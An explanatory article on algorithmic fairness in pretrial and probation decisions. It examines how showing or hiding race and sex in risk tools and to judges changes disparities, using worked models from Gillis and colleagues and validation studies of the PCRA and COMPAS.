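# Should decision makers see race and gender? How protected attributes change human judgement

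## What it means to show or hide a protected attribute

Prosecutors, judges, child-protection workers, recruiters and doctors usually know the race and sex of the people they make decisions about. Race and sex are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts treating people differently based on them. Many of these decision makers also consult a risk tool, a statistical instrument that scores how likely a person is to do something, such as commit a new offence or miss a court date. Developers usually leave race out of these tools, and some leave out sex as well. Some agencies also try blinding, which means removing a protected attribute, and sometimes the clues to it, from what the decision maker sees.

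Researchers and lawmakers still dispute whether showing or hiding a protected attribute makes decisions fairer. They often misunderstand each other because "using race" can refer to several acts by different people. A single bail case is enough to distinguish these acts.

### A bail hearing in Illinois

Illinois has abolished cash bail. A judge now decides at a hearing whether to hold a defendant until trial and, if not, on what conditions to release them, according to the Better Government Association, a watchdog and news organisation in the state. Suppose police in Illinois arrest a 30-year-old Black man for felony theft. He has one misdemeanour conviction and no job.

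Before the hearing, a pretrial officer writes a report for the judge. The template, the Illinois Office of Statewide Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Investigation Report*, has lines for the defendant's name, sex, age, address, work and health, but not race. It also includes his score on the revised Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI-R). The officer adds three points for the theft charge, two for the old conviction and one for unemployment, for a total of 6 out of 14. That puts the defendant in the third of six risk levels, and the template gives the judge that level's failure rate, 14.9%. A failure is a missed court date, a new arrest or, on the Illinois form, a technical breach of release conditions. Neither race nor sex is among the instrument's eight factors, so a white woman with the same charge, record and employment would also score 6.

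The developers built the Virginia pretrial tool from data that included demographic details, but they kept race and sex off the scoring sheet. A factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019) describes the data as 14,383 Virginia cases, gathered between October 2012 and December 2014, with each defendant's demographics, charge, supervision and outcome. The title of the developers' 2016 report begins with the words "Race and Gender Neutral". *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the "trainer", the procedure that produces a scoring rule from past cases, from the "screener", the rule itself. Here the screener is the sheet that the pretrial officer fills in. An attribute can be in the trainer's data but not in the screener.

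The Illinois General Assembly's *Pretrial data collection* statute requires jails, courts and prosecutors to report quarterly figures for each county, including the race, sex, ethnicity and age of people in jail before trial or on electronic monitors. It also calls for comparisons between judges' decisions and risk scores. If the judge detains the man, the state will count him by race, even though his race was not in the judge's report or the risk score. If the judge releases him without a monitor, the statute does not expressly require anyone to record his race, though the board that oversees the data may add that requirement. This gap matters because the race of people in jail is not enough to work out what share of Black defendants judges detain.

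And the judge knows his race anyway, because the hearing takes place in person or over a video link.

Collecting a protected attribute, modelling with it and displaying it are separate choices. Collecting an attribute means recording it. Modelling with it means using it in the formula that produces the score. Displaying it means showing it to the person who decides. Illinois officials collect and display sex but do not model with it. They collect race for at least some defendants, but neither model with it nor print it.

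Montana's courts combine the choices differently. They use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Its developers began with 960 possible factors in 746,525 cases and kept nine, according to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The data included demographics, according to the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. The nine factors cover age, the current charge, the criminal record and missed court dates, according to *How the PSA Works* by APPR, which supports courts that use the tool. The sample report in the Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* has the defendant's name and date of birth at the top but doesn't include sex or race.

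Sex can also enter an assessment indirectly. For domestic violence cases, the Illinois template has a second tool, the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment. None of its 13 items is the defendant's sex, but the tool ranks only men, so an officer has to know the defendant's sex to interpret the score.

Leaving a protected attribute off a form does little if the form includes a proxy, which is information that reveals the attribute indirectly, such as a name or an address. Imagine a town with two equally large districts. In one, 80 of every 100 residents are Black; in the other, 10 are. Someone who knows only a resident's district, and guesses accordingly, will be right about whether that person is Black 85 times in 100. The Illinois template includes the address and the Montana one includes the name. Formulas have the same weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a rule that leaves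 out race may still use something that correlates with it. Illinois lawmakers seem to have had this in mind, since the Illinois General Assembly's *Statewide risk-assessment tool* section directs the state's Supreme Court to consider a tool that does not discriminate by race, gender or neighbourhood.

### Four combinations of person and tool

A blind prediction is made without the protected attribute, and a group-aware prediction is made with it. The person who receives the prediction may or may not know the attribute, so there are four possible arrangements.

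| | Blind prediction | Group-aware prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind person** | A prosecutor reads a file without race or sex and gets a score calculated without them | The same prosecutor gets a score calculated separately for men and women |
| **Informed person** | The Illinois judge meets the defendant and gets a VPRAI-R score | The judge meets the defendant and gets a score calculated separately for men and women |

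The Illinois hearing belongs in the lower left cell, as does any hearing where a judge meets the defendant and receives a PSA score. Much of the debate about fair algorithms has left out that cell. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, point out that researchers typically analyse a tool as if its predictions took effect directly, whereas in many settings a person makes the final decision. The upper right cell is the oddest, because the score may undo the blinding. If a certain record earns 4 points for a woman and 6 for a man, a prosecutor who knows the scoring rule and sees a 6 for that record can infer that the defendant is a man.

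A judge who sees a protected attribute might treat a group worse because she dislikes it, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Or she might judge a person by what she believes is the average for their group because she lacks information about the individual, which is called statistical discrimination. Suppose 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women fail on release, and a judge who knows nothing else about the defendants detains anyone whose risk she puts above 25%. She will detain every man and release every woman. Her averages are correct, but 70 of every 100 men she detains would not have failed. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that better information about the individual may weaken statistical discrimination, which is one argument for giving judges a risk score.

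The judge may also have a biased belief, meaning a mistaken view of how groups differ. She might think that 40 men in 100 fail, for example, and so imagine a gap of 20 points when the true gap is 10. Gillis and colleagues build their formal model around a decision maker who overestimates the difference between groups and then receives a prediction. Economists have mostly neglected inaccurate beliefs. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) report in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that under 7% of empirical papers consider them. This neglect matters because a judge with a false belief can make exactly the same decisions as a judge who dislikes a group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the theory, describes a model in which an outside analyst can tell the two apart, but only with a series of evaluations of the same person.

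### Why researchers need what the tool leaves out

Researchers can test these ideas about judges only if someone has recorded the attribute. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received the PSA score only if the case number ended in an even digit. The score uses neither race nor sex, but the researchers had both on record for the 1,891 cases in their first batch. By their counts, the judge released 79% of women and 74% of men on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no money down, when the score was not provided. With the score, the figures were 84% and 72%, so the gap between the sexes was about 12 points instead of 5. There were only around 200 women in each arm, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. They found little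 effect on racial differences.

Checking a risk assessment tool for bias also requires data on race and gender. APPR says in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that the tool, known as the PSA, predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that its scores for missed court dates and new criminal activity predicted better for white people than for Native American people, and better for men than for women. The California Legislature's *SB 36* (2019) requires agencies to measure any bias in a pretrial tool by gender, race or ethnicity, and California Courts (2024) publish release rates broken down the same way.

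Developers are usually expected to keep protected attributes out of a decision tool, but someone needs that data to find out how the tool, or the people reading its scores, treat different groups. Holding the data has its own drawbacks. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends deciding in advance who may see it, for what purpose and for how long, but also warns that deleting the attribute doesn't guarantee fairness. If an organisation has never collected the attribute, auditors have to find a substitute. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) gives the example of a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupation but not their ethnicity, and proposes using public data, such as a census, to link occupation to ethnicity. The auditor then relies on a proxy that thorough blinding would remove, and gets an estimate rather than a count from actual records.

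The VPRAI-R data include only defendants who were free at some point before trial, because defendants who stay in jail can't miss a court date. If judges in the past detained one group more readily, the data include fewer of its members, and the missing ones are not a random sample.

### What people mean by "fair"

Suppose that a tool sorts 100 defendants from each of two groups into high and low risk, and that we could know what each of them would do if released.

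| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 people, 30 reoffend | 20 people, 12 reoffend |
| Low score | 50 people, 10 reoffend | 80 people, 16 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

This tool is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. Here the rate is 60% for a high score and 20% for a low one, in both columns. The false positive rate is the share of people with a high score among those who do not reoffend. In group A, 20 of the 60 people who do not reoffend had a high score. The false negative rate is the share of people with a low score among those who do reoffend.

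If a judge detains everyone with a high score, a prosecutor may call that fair because people with similar files are treated alike. A defence lawyer may answer that a harmless member of group A is three times as likely to be jailed as a harmless member of group B, and that a fair process would have equal error rates. A third person may look only at outcomes and object that 50 people from group A are in jail but only 20 from group B. The judge could satisfy this third critic by detaining 35 people from each group, but she would have to release 15 high scorers from group A and jail 15 low scorers from group B, and the prosecutor would object that people with similar files were no longer treated alike.

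Better engineering will not remove the conflict. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* reports that it is typically impossible to equalise different error measures across groups at the same time. In the example, the groups reoffend at different rates, 40% and 28%, so a calibrated but imperfect tool cannot have equal rates of both kinds of error across the groups. A judge can treat like files alike without knowing anyone's group, but nobody can deliberately aim for equal error rates or equal outcomes without knowing who belongs to which group, at least while designing the tool.

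### The case for hiding and the case for showing

The argument for hiding a protected attribute is that a prosecutor who does not know a defendant's race cannot treat him worse because of it, even if she would otherwise do so without admitting or realising it. Kleinberg and colleagues draw on behavioural research to argue that people often cannot say accurately why they chose as they did, so asking them is a poor safeguard, as is relying on their good faith. Blinding requires neither, but it does require that proxies for race are also removed, or at least that the prosecutor does not infer race from them.

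The case for showing decision makers a protected attribute is that the files they judge may be biased, so treating identical files identically can be unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of college admissions, where teachers' recommendation letters may carry racial bias. Suppose teachers rate Black pupils one point lower, out of ten, than white pupils who go on to earn the same college grades. A formula without access to race treats every 7 the same, but a formula with access can give a Black applicant's 7 the weight of a white applicant's 8. A similar problem could arise at a bail hearing. If the police in one part of town charge Black residents for conduct they overlook in white residents, an old conviction is weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one, and only a judge or formula with access to race can adjust for this.

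Including race to correct for a biased criminal record requires an accurate measure of the outcome, and it is doubtful that bail has one. College grades may be a tolerable measure of how students do. Rearrest is a worse measure of crime, and possibly a biased one, as *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* warns. Suppose two groups offend equally often, but the police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter of those in the other. The first group will look twice as risky in the data, and a group-aware tool will add that difference to every member's score. Developers who included race to correct for bias in convictions would then have introduced bias from arrests. A judge who knows the defendant's race faces a similar risk. She may discount his conviction because she knows how the police work in his neighbourhood, or she may overestimate his risk because of a false belief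 about Black men. Only evidence about real decisions can show which is more common.

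## Theory: what happens when a person with biased beliefs receives a prediction

Gillis and colleagues formally model how a risk tool changes the decisions of someone with a false belief about a group. They compare automation, where a prediction takes effect directly, with assistance, where a person sees the prediction and then decides. They first posted the paper in October 2021 and last revised the public version in September 2023.

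### The model, with an example

Suppose a pretrial officer has to estimate how many of 100 check-ins a released defendant will miss. Women actually miss 20 on average and men miss 22, so the true gap between the averages, Δ, is 2. The officer believes that women miss 16 and men miss 26, so her believed gap, δ, is 10.

People of the same sex also differ from one another, with variance σ² (the noise). If σ² = 100, the standard deviation is 10 check-ins, so a person's sex is a poor guide to what he or she will do.

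The prior variance, τ², measures how unsure the officer is about each group's average before she sees any prediction. With τ² = 25, she thinks either of her two estimates could easily be off by 5. A stubborn officer would have a smaller τ². The tool's developers have records of n past defendants, half of them women. With n = 40, they have 20 of each sex.

A blind tool gives everyone the average of all 40 records, which should be about 21. A group-aware tool averages women's and men's records separately, so on average it gives 20 for a woman and 22 for a man. If these estimates take effect directly, the expected gap is 0 with the blind tool and 2 with the group-aware one.

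Now suppose the officer makes the final estimate by combining the tool's figure with her own belief using Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to whichever is more precise. The group-aware figure for men rests on 20 records, so its variance is 100/20 = 5. Her belief has a variance of 25, five times as large, so she gives the tool five-sixths of the weight. On average, she lowers her estimate for men from 26 to 22.7 and raises her estimate for women from 16 to 19.3, which reduces the gap from 10 to 3.3.

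With the blind tool, the gap stays at 10, because an average over men and women together contains no information about how they differ. An estimate of 21 is halfway between her two beliefs, so she has no reason to change either. If the estimate were 24, she would conclude that she had been too optimistic about everyone and raise both figures by 2.5, to 18.5 and 28.5.

| | Expected gap between men and women | In the example |
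|---|---|---|
| Blind tool decides alone | 0 | 0 |
| Group-aware tool decides alone | Δ | 2 |
| Officer decides with blind tool | δ | 10 |
| Officer decides with group-aware tool | (σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²) | 3.3 |

The formula in the last row is a weighted average of the believed gap and the true gap. More records put more weight on the true gap. With 400 records the gap would be 2.2, and with 4 it would be 7.3. A more stubborn officer gives more weight to the believed gap. An officer with τ² = 1 would still have a gap of 8.7 after seeing the tool built on 40 records.

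### The reversal theorem and its conditions

Leaving sex out of the tool reduces the expected gap from 2 to 0 when the tool decides alone, but raises it from 3.3 to 10 when the officer decides. Gillis and colleagues prove this reversal, which requires that the officer sees the defendant's sex, is right about which group misses more check-ins, exaggerates the difference (δ > Δ > 0), and has enough doubt to learn from the tool. If her believed gap were exactly right, the expected gap would be 2 with either tool.

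The gaps in the table are averages over many possible sets of records. The blind tool's gap is 0 in every set, but the group-aware tool's gap in any one set of 40 records could easily be 3 points above or below its average of 2. In about a quarter of these sets, the women would appear to miss more check-ins than the men.

The blind tool leaves the officer's believed gap unchanged only if the sample is also balanced. Pretrial data usually include far more men than women. As an extension of the model, suppose that 36 of the 40 records are men's and 4 are women's. The pooled average then mostly reflects men, and it is about 21.8, while the officer expected 25. She lowers her estimate for men a good deal and her estimate for women hardly at all, which reduces the gap to 7.2. The group-aware tool works less well than before, leaving a gap of 4.4, because its figure for women is based on only 4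 people. The reversal still holds but is much weaker.

In an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Gillis writes that Washington State's facial recognition law and the EU's AI Act concentrate on the algorithm, although the people who use it also shape the result. In the example, a regulator who compared only the two tools' outputs would find a gap of 0 with the blind tool and 2 with the other, and might require the blind tool. The officer's decisions would then differ by 10 points between men and women, instead of 3.3 with the other tool.

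### Why accuracy and equality need not conflict

Leaving out a protected attribute can reduce disparity without reducing accuracy, even when the tool decides alone. A group-aware tool splits its records in two, so each average rests on half as many people and is noisier. If the true gap is small, the extra noise adds more error than the information about sex removes. Gillis and colleagues put the boundary at 2σ/√n, which is about 3.2 in the example. The true gap of 2 is below it, so the blind tool has both the smaller disparity and the smaller error. If the true gap were 4, the blind tool would still have the smaller disparity but would be less accurate.

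The next table extends the example to show both cases. The error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true average for the person's group. The calculation assumes that the officer is right about the midpoint between the averages for men and women and wrong only about the gap, which she still believes to be 10.

| | Gap (true gap 2) | Error (true gap 2) | Gap (true gap 4) | Error (true gap 4) |
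|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind tool alone | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Group-aware tool alone | 2 | 5.0 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Officer with blind tool | 10 | 17.7 | 10 | 10.7 |
| Officer with group-aware tool | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5 | 3.7 |

If the tools make the decisions alone and the true gap is 4, choosing between them means choosing between accuracy and a smaller gap. When the officer makes the decision, the group-aware tool leads to both more accurate decisions and a smaller gap, because it corrects the exaggerated belief that caused both the error and the gap. Validation studies can measure how much accuracy real tools lose when developers leave out sex or race.

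These errors are small next to the noise. Even a perfect estimate of the male average would be off by about 10 check-ins for an individual man. But small differences between estimates can matter a great deal if the officer acts on a cut-off. Suppose she puts an electronic monitor on anyone she expects to miss 25 or more check-ins. If the true gap is 2 and she uses the blind tool, she typically expects each man to miss 26, so she monitors every man and no women. With the group-aware tool, she typically monitors nobody. The cut-off is not part of the model, and the result depends on where it is set. At 22, she would monitor every man with either tool.

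### An officer who believes in too small a gap

The theorem assumes that the officer exaggerates the gap between men and women. Suppose instead that she believes they miss the same number of check-ins, so that δ = 0. With the blind tool she treats them alike, and the disparity is 0. With the group-aware tool she learns that men miss more, and the disparity rises to 1.7. Leaving sex out of the tool therefore reduces the disparity, as it does under automation. It also makes her estimates slightly more accurate, because the true gap is small and the tool's measure of it is noisy. If the true gap were 6, there would again be a trade-off, because the group-aware tool would make her estimates much more accurate but raise the disparity from 0 to 5.

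So a group-aware tool moves the officer's gap from the one she believed in towards the one in the data. Whether that helps or harms equality depends on whether she had overestimated or underestimated the gap. Some judges may behave as if δ were 0 even though they suspect that the groups differ, because they think it wrong, or unlawful, to act on the difference. A group-aware score would include the difference in a number they do use.

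A court usually has several decision makers, and they will not all make the same mistake. If the court in the example has two officers, one who believes in a gap of 10 and one who believes in no gap, the blind tool leaves their gaps at 10 and 0, so a man's treatment depends heavily on which officer he gets. With the group-aware tool, the gaps are 3.3 and 1.7. The second officer treats defendants less equally than with the blind tool, but the two officers agree much more closely.

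False beliefs may persist if people rarely collect the evidence that would correct them. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, summarises a model by Komiyama and Noda (2024) of an unprejudiced firm that hires from two equally able groups. The firm has less information about the smaller group, may underestimate that group, and can keep doing so even as it updates its beliefs. The proposed remedy is a temporary subsidy for hiring from the smaller group, so that the firm learns about it. A pretrial court has a similar problem because it never finds out what the people it detained would have done if released.

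### What follows if the person cannot see the group

Gillis and colleagues' officer knows each defendant's sex. If neither she nor the tool had this information, she would have to give everyone the same estimate and the gap would be 0. But proxies for sex in the file could preserve part of the gap. To extend the example, suppose the file includes a clue to the defendant's sex that is right 85% of the time, and the officer treats her guess as certain. She would estimate 26 for 85% of the men and 15% of the women. The gap would be 7 points, so hiding sex but leaving the clue would remove only 3 of the original 10 points.

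In the remaining arrangement, the tool uses the group but the officer cannot see it. In this simple model the tool produces only two estimates, one for each sex, so an officer who knew how it worked could tell men from women, and the gap would return to 3.3. If she did not infer sex from the estimate, she would move her own estimate of 21 most of the way towards the figure she received, and the gap would be about 1.7.

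The case for showing decision makers only the tool's output is stronger if the aim is equal error rates. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2017) proves that if a tool has equal error rates across groups and the decision maker acts only on its output, the decisions will also have equal error rates. A decision maker who also sees each person's group, and who wants to make the best decision in each case, will generally have reason to treat people with the same score differently, unless the groups have nearly the same rate of the outcome or the available information predicts the outcome perfectly.

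In the previous section's two groups of 100 defendants each, 40 people reoffend in group A and 28 in group B. Suppose developers build a tool that gives a high score to three-quarters of those who reoffend and a quarter of those who do not, so its false positive and false negative rates are both 25% in each group. In group A, 45 people have a high score and 30 of them (67%) reoffend. In group B, 39 have a high score and 21 of them (54%) reoffend. Suppose also that a judge detains anyone whose risk she puts above 60%.

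If she cannot see the groups, she knows only that 51 of the 84 high scorers reoffend, just under 61%. She detains all of them, and the error rates stay equal. If she can see the groups, she detains the high scorers in group A and releases everyone in group B, so her false positive rate is 25% in group A and 0 in group B. She has no false beliefs or ill will, but her use of accurate information has undone the developers' work.

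Both biased and unbiased officers can turn a blind tool's equal scores into unequal decisions, so correcting people's beliefs will not ensure equal error rates. Equal error rates require either hiding a person's group from the officer or persuading her to ignore it.

### When the data are biased

The model assumes that the records measure what the officer is trying to estimate. If the police watch one group more closely, arrest records may not do that. To extend the model, suppose that two groups offend equally often but differ by 8 points in the records. The formula then applies with 8 in place of the true gap of zero.

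An officer who began with a believed gap of 10 would end up at 8.3 with the group-aware tool and at 10 with the blind one. The group-aware tool reduces the disparity here only because her belief was even further from the truth than the arrest data. An officer who began, correctly, with a believed gap of 0 would end up at 6.7. More data would make this second officer's error worse, because the estimate would settle more firmly on 8.

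If the officer discounted the tool's figures to allow for uneven policing, she would be relying on the same judgement the tool was supposed to correct. The theorem therefore cannot justify adding race to a tool trained on arrests until someone has shown that the recorded gap is closer to the true gap than the one judges already believe in.

### When people do not update by Bayes' rule

The result for the blind tool depends on the officer understanding what it leaves out. She sees 21, realises it is an average for men and women together, and adjusts it using her own beliefs about sex. Many people may not reason like that. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments on demand prediction that people tend towards "naive advice weighting", in which they take a constant weighted average of their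 own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they know something the algorithm does not.

Suppose that the officer always moves halfway from her own estimate to the tool's prediction. With the blind tool, her estimate for men falls from 26 to 23.5 and her estimate for women rises from 16 to 18.5, leaving a gap of 5. With the group-aware tool, she ends up at 24 and 18, a gap of 6. Under this assumption, the reversal disappears. As long as men really do miss more check-ins, the blind tool will always leave her with a smaller gap, however exaggerated her beliefs, because she mistakes an average for everyone for an estimate about men.

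Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which inputs an algorithm uses helps them judge when to depart from it, which is normally good. But an officer who learns that the tool doesn't use sex as an input may decide that her beliefs about sex supply information missing from the score, and adjust for them. A notice that a score is "race and gender neutral" could therefore widen the gap that the blind score was meant to close. Whether people treat blind scores like Bayesians or like naive averagers is an empirical question, which is one reason Balakrishnan and colleagues' laboratory experiment matters.

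An officer may also be harsher to men out of dislike rather than mistaken beliefs. If she adds 3 points to every man's estimate out of dislike, her gap with the group-aware tool is 6.3, and more data will not remove those 3 points because evidence in the model changes only beliefs. According to the special issue's introduction, Hu and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of bias in microlending, where evaluators favoured women. In their simulations, removing either kind made lending fairer and more profitable. The abstract for Gillis and colleagues' June 2025 talk describes a model that covers the decision maker's preferences as well as her beliefs and updating.

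### Choosing what the person sees

A designer can do more than include the attribute or leave it out. Economists call this kind of problem information design. One party chooses what another will see, knowing that the other will then make her own decision. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley tried to influence law school admissions by giving the admissions committee applicants' test scores in broad bands instead of exact figures.

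Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), who give the Berkeley example in *Algorithm Design*, study a designer who cares about both accuracy and equal errors between groups. The designer can restrict or blur the inputs, but somebody else, who cares only about accuracy, chooses the decision rule. What the designer should do depends on whether the inputs are "group-balanced", meaning that each group's best rule makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. Inputs are skewed if, for instance, a hospital records rich patients' health so much better than poor patients' that even the best rule for the poor makes fewer errors for the rich.

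If the inputs are strictly balanced, banning the use of group identity leaves every such designer worse off, whatever weight they put on fairness. If the inputs are skewed, some designers gain nothing from access to group identity. *Algorithm Design* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, keeps the conclusion that banning group identity is a mistake when inputs are not skewed.

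This is weaker support for showing people the attribute than it looks. Liang and colleagues compare the best a designer can do with group identity against the best without it, and the best use of group identity may be to blur another input for one group only. Simply showing the decision maker each person's group can be worse than hiding it. Even if the decision rule never includes group identity as an input, two people with identical files could have different chances because the designer blurred one person's file. Liang and colleagues leave open whether that counts as treating them differently. Their decision maker also has accurate beliefs, unlike Gillis and colleagues' officer.

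*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a decision maker whose preferences differ from the designer's. One example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a social worker sees a risk score and decides whether to investigate a report, unless the score is high enough to require an investigation. Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the risk of harm is above 30%, but the worker finds investigations burdensome and opens one only at 50% or more. If the tool separates families at 40% from families at 60%, she investigates only those at 60%. If it puts equal numbers of both into one category with an average risk of 50%, she investigates them all, as the agency wants, so the less informative tool leads to better decisions.

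In this example the agency could take the decision away from the worker. But Xu proves that the most informative tool can be the wrong choice even when the agency has that option, because the worker may know things the tool does not. The agency benefits from leaving the decision to her only if her knowledge could lead her to either decision and the agency would agree with her in both cases if it knew the same things. Suppose the tool puts a family at 40% and the worker's knowledge would move that to either 20% or 60%. She and the agency would agree in both cases, so the agency should let her decide. If her knowledge would move it only to 35% or 60%, the agency would want an investigation either way and gains nothing by letting her decide.

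Coarser information may also help people who share the designer's aims but reason badly about probabilities. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing a detailed score with a few categories, with boundaries chosen to suit the person's bias. They also derive an approximately optimal set of categories for a designer who cannot observe what the decision maker knows. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024), in *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, report from an experiment with loan underwriters that well-chosen categories can improve decisions despite the lost information. Coarsening will not correct the officer's mistake about men and women, however, because a blind score grouped into categories still contains no information about how the sexes differ.

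All of these designs require some knowledge of how the decision maker will respond. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) suggest measuring this directly. Researchers record how often people classify cases correctly after seeing each probability that an AI system might report, then use the resulting curve to decide which cases to automate and what to disclose in the rest. The method needs no theory of how people update their beliefs, but it assumes that the curve stays the same when the disclosure policy changes. To apply it to disparities between groups, researchers would need a separate curve for each group, so they would have to know which group the person in each case belonged to.

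## Validation studies: what risk tools lose or gain when sex or race is left out

In Gillis and colleagues' model, a group-aware tool helps an officer who exaggerates the difference between two groups, and how much it helps depends on the size of the true difference. Researchers estimate that difference with validation studies, which compare the scores a tool gave people with what those people did over the next year or two.

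US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide whom to supervise most closely. Lowenkamp, Holsinger and Cohen (2015) checked its scores for 113,281 people, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018). Within 12 months, police rearrested 4% of people at the lowest risk level, 12% and 23% at the next two, and 35% at the highest.

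Researchers usually test how well a tool ranks people by risk and whether it is calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. They measure ranking with a statistic called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A tool that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The PCRA's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77.

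A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. If it overstated every woman's risk by 12 points, the ranking of the women and the AUC among them would not change. This weakens some older evidence that "gender-neutral" tools suit women. *Women's risk factors and their contributions to existing risk/needs assessment* (2010) found that such tools predicted women's outcomes well in seven of eight samples, but good prediction among women does not show that a woman and a man with the same score have the same risk.

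### Sex: the same score, a different risk

Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) expected to find little bias when they tested the PCRA, which leaves out sex, on 14,310 federal offenders. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, reports that the tool predicted arrests strongly for both sexes but overestimated women's risk. Among people with a "moderate" score, 52% of men and 37% of women reoffended. At any given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

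The women's scores were slightly lower on average, entirely because men had longer criminal records, but the two distributions overlapped by 87%. So the scores reflected some of the difference between the sexes through criminal history, but not enough.

The best-known data on this subject come from Broward County, Florida, where officials used a commercial tool called COMPAS that scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica, a US news organisation, published the scores and criminal records in 2016. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compares women's and men's reoffending rates at each score. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with over 60% of the men. Across the whole scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored about two points lower.

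The federal and Broward studies cover different tools and populations but find a gap in the same direction and of roughly the same size. The Broward rates may be too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected ProPublica's two-year file and found that reoffenders begin to outnumber non-reoffenders at a score of almost 7, rather than just above 5, as in the original file.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same record, and 800 of them are men. If released, 50% of the men and 35% of the women would reoffend, which makes 400 men and 70 women. A tool that leaves out sex, trained on people like them, would give everyone a risk of 47%. That is 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women. The women's error is four times as large because there are four times as many men, so the average is closer to the men's rate.

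If a judge detains anyone with a risk above 45%, she would detain all 1,000 people using the blind score, including 130 women who would not have reoffended. With sex-specific scores, she would release the 200 women and detain the 800 men. If her cut-off is 48%, she would release everyone using the blind score but still detain the 800 men using sex-specific scores.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that courts could use sex-specific scores to detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. Suppose the example also includes defendants with lighter records, of whom 40% of the men and 25% of the women would reoffend. With the same mix of sexes, their blind score is 37%, so every woman with the heavier record ranks above every man with the lighter one, although her risk is 35% and his is 40%. Suppose the judge has detained 100 women with the heavier record. Releasing them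 and detaining 88 men with the lighter record instead would prevent the same 35 offences with 12 fewer people in jail. But those 88 men would have gone free under the blind tool, which is why critics say sex-specific tools discriminate against men.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe relying on a sex-neutral score in this setting as taste-based discrimination against women. A judge who knows that women's scores are inflated and applies the usual cut-off anyway in effect holds women to a stricter standard. Still, the term normally implies dislike, and a court may leave sex out of the score on principle.

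### Ways to take account of sex

A judge who meets the defendant could adjust a blind score herself. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention anecdotal reports that some judges already discount women's scores. In the example above the right discount is 12 points, but the judge can't work that out from the score alone, because the discount depends on the share of women in the developers' data. If half of the 1,000 defendants had been women, the blind score would have been 42.5% and the right discount would have been 7.5 points. Without validation results for each sex, she has to rely on her own beliefs, like the officer in Gillis and colleagues' model.

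Skeem and colleagues suggest giving officers separate results for women and men. Officers would still score everyone on the same sheet, but they would read a "moderate" score as a 37% risk for a woman and a 52% risk for a man. Developers can also build a separate tool for each sex. Wisconsin uses sex-specific tools, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

Developers of youth assessments face the same problem. *Comparing meters to yards* examined 241,596 young people in ten US states and tested several ways to make a widely used assessment more accurate. It describes girls as often "overclassified", meaning that staff place them in a higher risk category than their behaviour warrants. Because these categories determine supervision as well as services, a girl may spend longer under supervision than a boy who is equally likely to offend.

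Including an attribute in a tool does not guarantee calibration, however. According to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, Monahan, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2017) found that the PCRA, which includes age, still overestimated reoffending among people aged 41 and over and underestimated it among those aged 25 and under. Presumably the tool gave age too few points to reflect the real difference. Skeem and colleagues likewise cautioned that nobody knew whether tools that include sex overestimate women's risk any less than tools that omit it.

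### How much race adds

The federal data show a different pattern for race than for sex. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) compared PCRA scores with rearrests for 34,794 Black and white offenders and found that a given score corresponded to about the same probability of rearrest in both groups. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and about 69% of that difference came from criminal history.

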